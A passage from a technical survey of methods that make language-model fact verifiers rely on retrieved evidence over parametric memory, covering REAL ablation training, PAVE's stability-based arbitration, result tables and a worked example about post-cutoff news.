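This nearly eliminated answers from memory on the same kind of question. Llama-2-7b-chat's memorization ratio fell from 40.0 to 0.7 percent, slightly below the 1.2 percent from ordinary fine-tuning on the substituted answers. The results were much weaker on StrategyQA's true-or-false questions, although Zhang and colleagues say that the trained models generalize well. Llama-2-7b-chat's ratio fell only from 35.2 to 31.8 percent, and its accuracy fell from 73.5 to 64.9 percent. The other two models became more accurate, but their ratios fell by only 4 or 5 points. A model can therefore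 learn to copy an unfamiliar name from a passage without learning to base a verdict on evidence.

As a side effect, both kinds of training lowered Llama-2-7b-chat's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell from 21.7 to 17.1 percent with reinforcement learning and to 14.1 percent with fine-tuning.

One reason for the poor transfer may be that verification often requires both evidence and memory. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) told models that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, then asked whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. To answer, a model has to combine the false premise with its stored knowledge that cacti grow in deserts. When premises contradicted its knowledge, GPT-4o's accuracy was near the 50 percent expected from guessing, and fine-tuning on 160 examples helped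 only marginally. When the premise only added new information, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 90 percent. Yamin and colleagues also warn that such training can damage stored knowledge, which a strict verifier still needs to interpret evidence.

### REAL: training on missing evidence

Deng and colleagues designed a training method specifically for claim verifiers, called Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning, or REAL. Each training claim c appears twice. With its full set of sentences S, the target is the correct label l\* and the evidence E\*. With the evidence removed, the target is "not enough information" (NEI) and an empty list of citations, written ∅. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

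L = −log P(l\*, E\* | c, S) − log P(NEI, ∅ | c, S \ E\*)

Suppose a verifier gives the correct output a probability of 0.9 when it has the evidence, but gives abstention a probability of 0.2 when the evidence is removed. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 + 1.61 = 1.72. Raising the probability of abstention to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.21. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the first term, so it never penalizes the verifier for keeping its verdict when the evidence is removed.

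Because annotators leave some supporting sentences unmarked, deleting only the marked ones could teach the verifier to ignore good evidence. Deng and colleagues therefore had three language models look for more evidence and added the sentences that a majority chose.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER alone and tested it on all four datasets from their ablation study. Each cell shows label accuracy with all the evidence, then Immediate Sensitivity, the share of that accuracy lost after one deletion:

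| Dataset | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.08 / 43.79 | 96.18 / 10.75 | 95.66 / 99.06 |
| SciFact | 82.66 / 47.72 | 90.04 / 9.77 | 89.39 / 92.19 |
| Climate-FEVER | 69.35 / 37.14 | 84.45 / 3.92 | 74.86 / 95.58 |
| Check-COVID | 83.05 / 44.72 | 87.91 / 9.24 | 88.90 / 92.64 |

Training with REAL led the verifier to abstain when its evidence was removed, including on subjects outside its training data. Accuracy on FEVER rose from 83.08 to 95.66 percent, but ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better, so the gain does not come from the paired inputs. On Climate-FEVER, REAL was almost 10 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. Part of that gap may come from abstaining on weak evidence, which the test does not credit.

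Deng and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity after ordinary fine-tuning to parametric knowledge. But the study used no claims labeled "not enough information", so the ordinary fine-tuned verifier was trained on thousands of examples labeled "supported" or "refuted" and none where abstaining was correct. It would probably have stopped abstaining whether or not it relied on parametric knowledge.

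The fine-tuned verifier still labeled about 86 percent of FEVER claims correctly after the evidence it cited was removed, which random guessing would not produce. But RoBERTa had reached 79.1 percent on the two-label version of FEVER from the claims alone, using whatever mixture of wording cues and recalled facts it had. Unmarked evidence in the remaining text could account for part of the difference. The 10.75 figure therefore shows that the verifier could reach most verdicts without the cited sentences, but not that fine-tuning made it rely more on memory. A fairer comparison would fine-tune another verifier on FEVER with its ordinary "not enough information" claims included, to show how much of REAL's effect comes from the paired inputs and how much from simply seeing that label.

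REAL also tests only missing evidence, not contrary evidence. A verifier could do well on the ablation test by checking whether a relevant sentence is present, returning a verdict from its parametric knowledge if so, and abstaining if not. It would still override every passage that contradicted that knowledge. The loss does not rule this out, because FEVER's evidence comes from Wikipedia and usually agrees with the model's parametric knowledge. Testing the trained verifier on VitaminC's paired revisions would show whether its verdicts depend on the content of the evidence or only on its presence.

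### PAVE's method for choosing a source

Sun and colleagues propose an arbitration method that needs no training. It runs the verifier K times on the claim alone and K times with the evidence, recording the probability of "true" each time. It then measures how much each set of probabilities varies, using Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(average p) − average H(p)

H is the binary entropy, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. If every run gives the same probability, the divergence is 0. The method compares the two sets through

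Δ = JSD(claim alone) − JSD(with evidence)

and uses the memory verdict if Δ is at or below a threshold, which Sun and colleagues set between −0.08 and −0.06 on separate data. Otherwise it uses the verdict reached with evidence. Memory therefore prevails only when it is clearly the more stable of the two.

For example, suppose five runs with evidence give 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Their average, 0.58, has an entropy of 0.98, and each run has an entropy of 0.47, so the divergence is the difference, 0.51. If all five runs on the claim alone give 0.2, their divergence is 0, so Δ is −0.51 and the method returns "refuted" from memory.

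Stability is a poor guide to truth in some cases. A fluent fabrication that the model reads the same way every time has a divergence of 0, so it ranks above even a firm and correct memory. A model that answers 0.5 on every run also counts as perfectly stable, although that answer doesn't indicate whether the claim is true.

The table shows accuracy with K = 5. "Overall" is the average of the results with wrong and right evidence. The last column repeats each model's accuracy from memory in PAVE's main test:

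| Model | Wrong evidence | Right evidence | Overall | Best alternative, overall | Memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.4 | 67.1 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| Phi-4 | 52.4 | 63.6 | 58.0 | 59.6 | 42.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.2 | 63.0 | 57.1 | 50.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.8 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 61.5 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.1 | 65.0 | 58.1 | 62.2 | 60.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 59.0 | 65.2 | 62.1 | 58.1 | 61.3 |

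A simpler method called ContextEval, in which the model judges whether the evidence is correct and picks a source accordingly, nearly matched the stability method on GPT-4o-mini and beat it on Phi-4. On Gemini, prompting the model to compare its own answer with the evidence step by step did better by 4 points. The stability method's clearest advantage was on Mistral-7B. It requires ten runs per claim, although Sun and colleagues found that six were nearly as good.

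They do not compare the method with using the model's memory alone. If the claims were similar to those in the main test, memory alone would have beaten the method on GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-32B and Gemini. The comparison is rough, as Mistral-7B's implausibly low memory score shows, but an arbitration method should at least beat both sources it chooses between.

The overall score also assumes that half of all evidence is wrong, so a verifier that always returned the verdict its evidence supported would score 50. If more than about 58 to 65 percent of the evidence were right, depending on the model, that verifier would be more accurate than the stability method. No real verifier follows its evidence that reliably, so the actual threshold is higher. Still, arbitration is most useful where searches often return false pages, and much less useful for a curated collection.

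### A true claim about last week's news

Suppose a finance minister resigned last week, after the model's training cutoff. The claim is true, but the model remembers the minister as still in office, so its prior verdict is "refuted". The table gives the likely result for each method, judging from how it works:

| Method | Search finds a clear report | Search finds only irrelevant pages |
|---|---|---|
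| Masking names | Supported | Depends on the verifier's training |
| Bob's opinion prompt | Probably supported | More likely to abstain |
| Context-aware decoding | Supported, with memory pushed aside | Refuted, since nothing offsets memory |
| Reinforcement learning on swapped answers | Probably supported | May force an answer, since training penalized giving neither |
| REAL | Probably supported, but untested against contrary memory | Not enough information |
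| Confidence routing | Refuted if memory is more confident | Probably refuted |
| PAVE's stability method | Supported if the evidence gives stable verdicts | Probably refuted |

The arbitration methods are the most likely to reject a true report. If a model consistently refutes claims about new events, as Phi-4 does, a stability test would treat that consistency as a sign of reliable memory. Sun and colleagues accept that a verifier should not keep its prior verdict on events after the training cutoff, but their selection rule does not use dates. A system could add a date check that disregards memory whenever a claim concerns a recent event, with a generous margin because cutoffs are only approximate.

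If the resignation were a hoax and the search returned a fabricated report, the strict methods would generally accept the report. The model's memory would be little help, because the model would label both true and false news "refuted" by default. A verifier would have to look for independent reports and check who published them and when.
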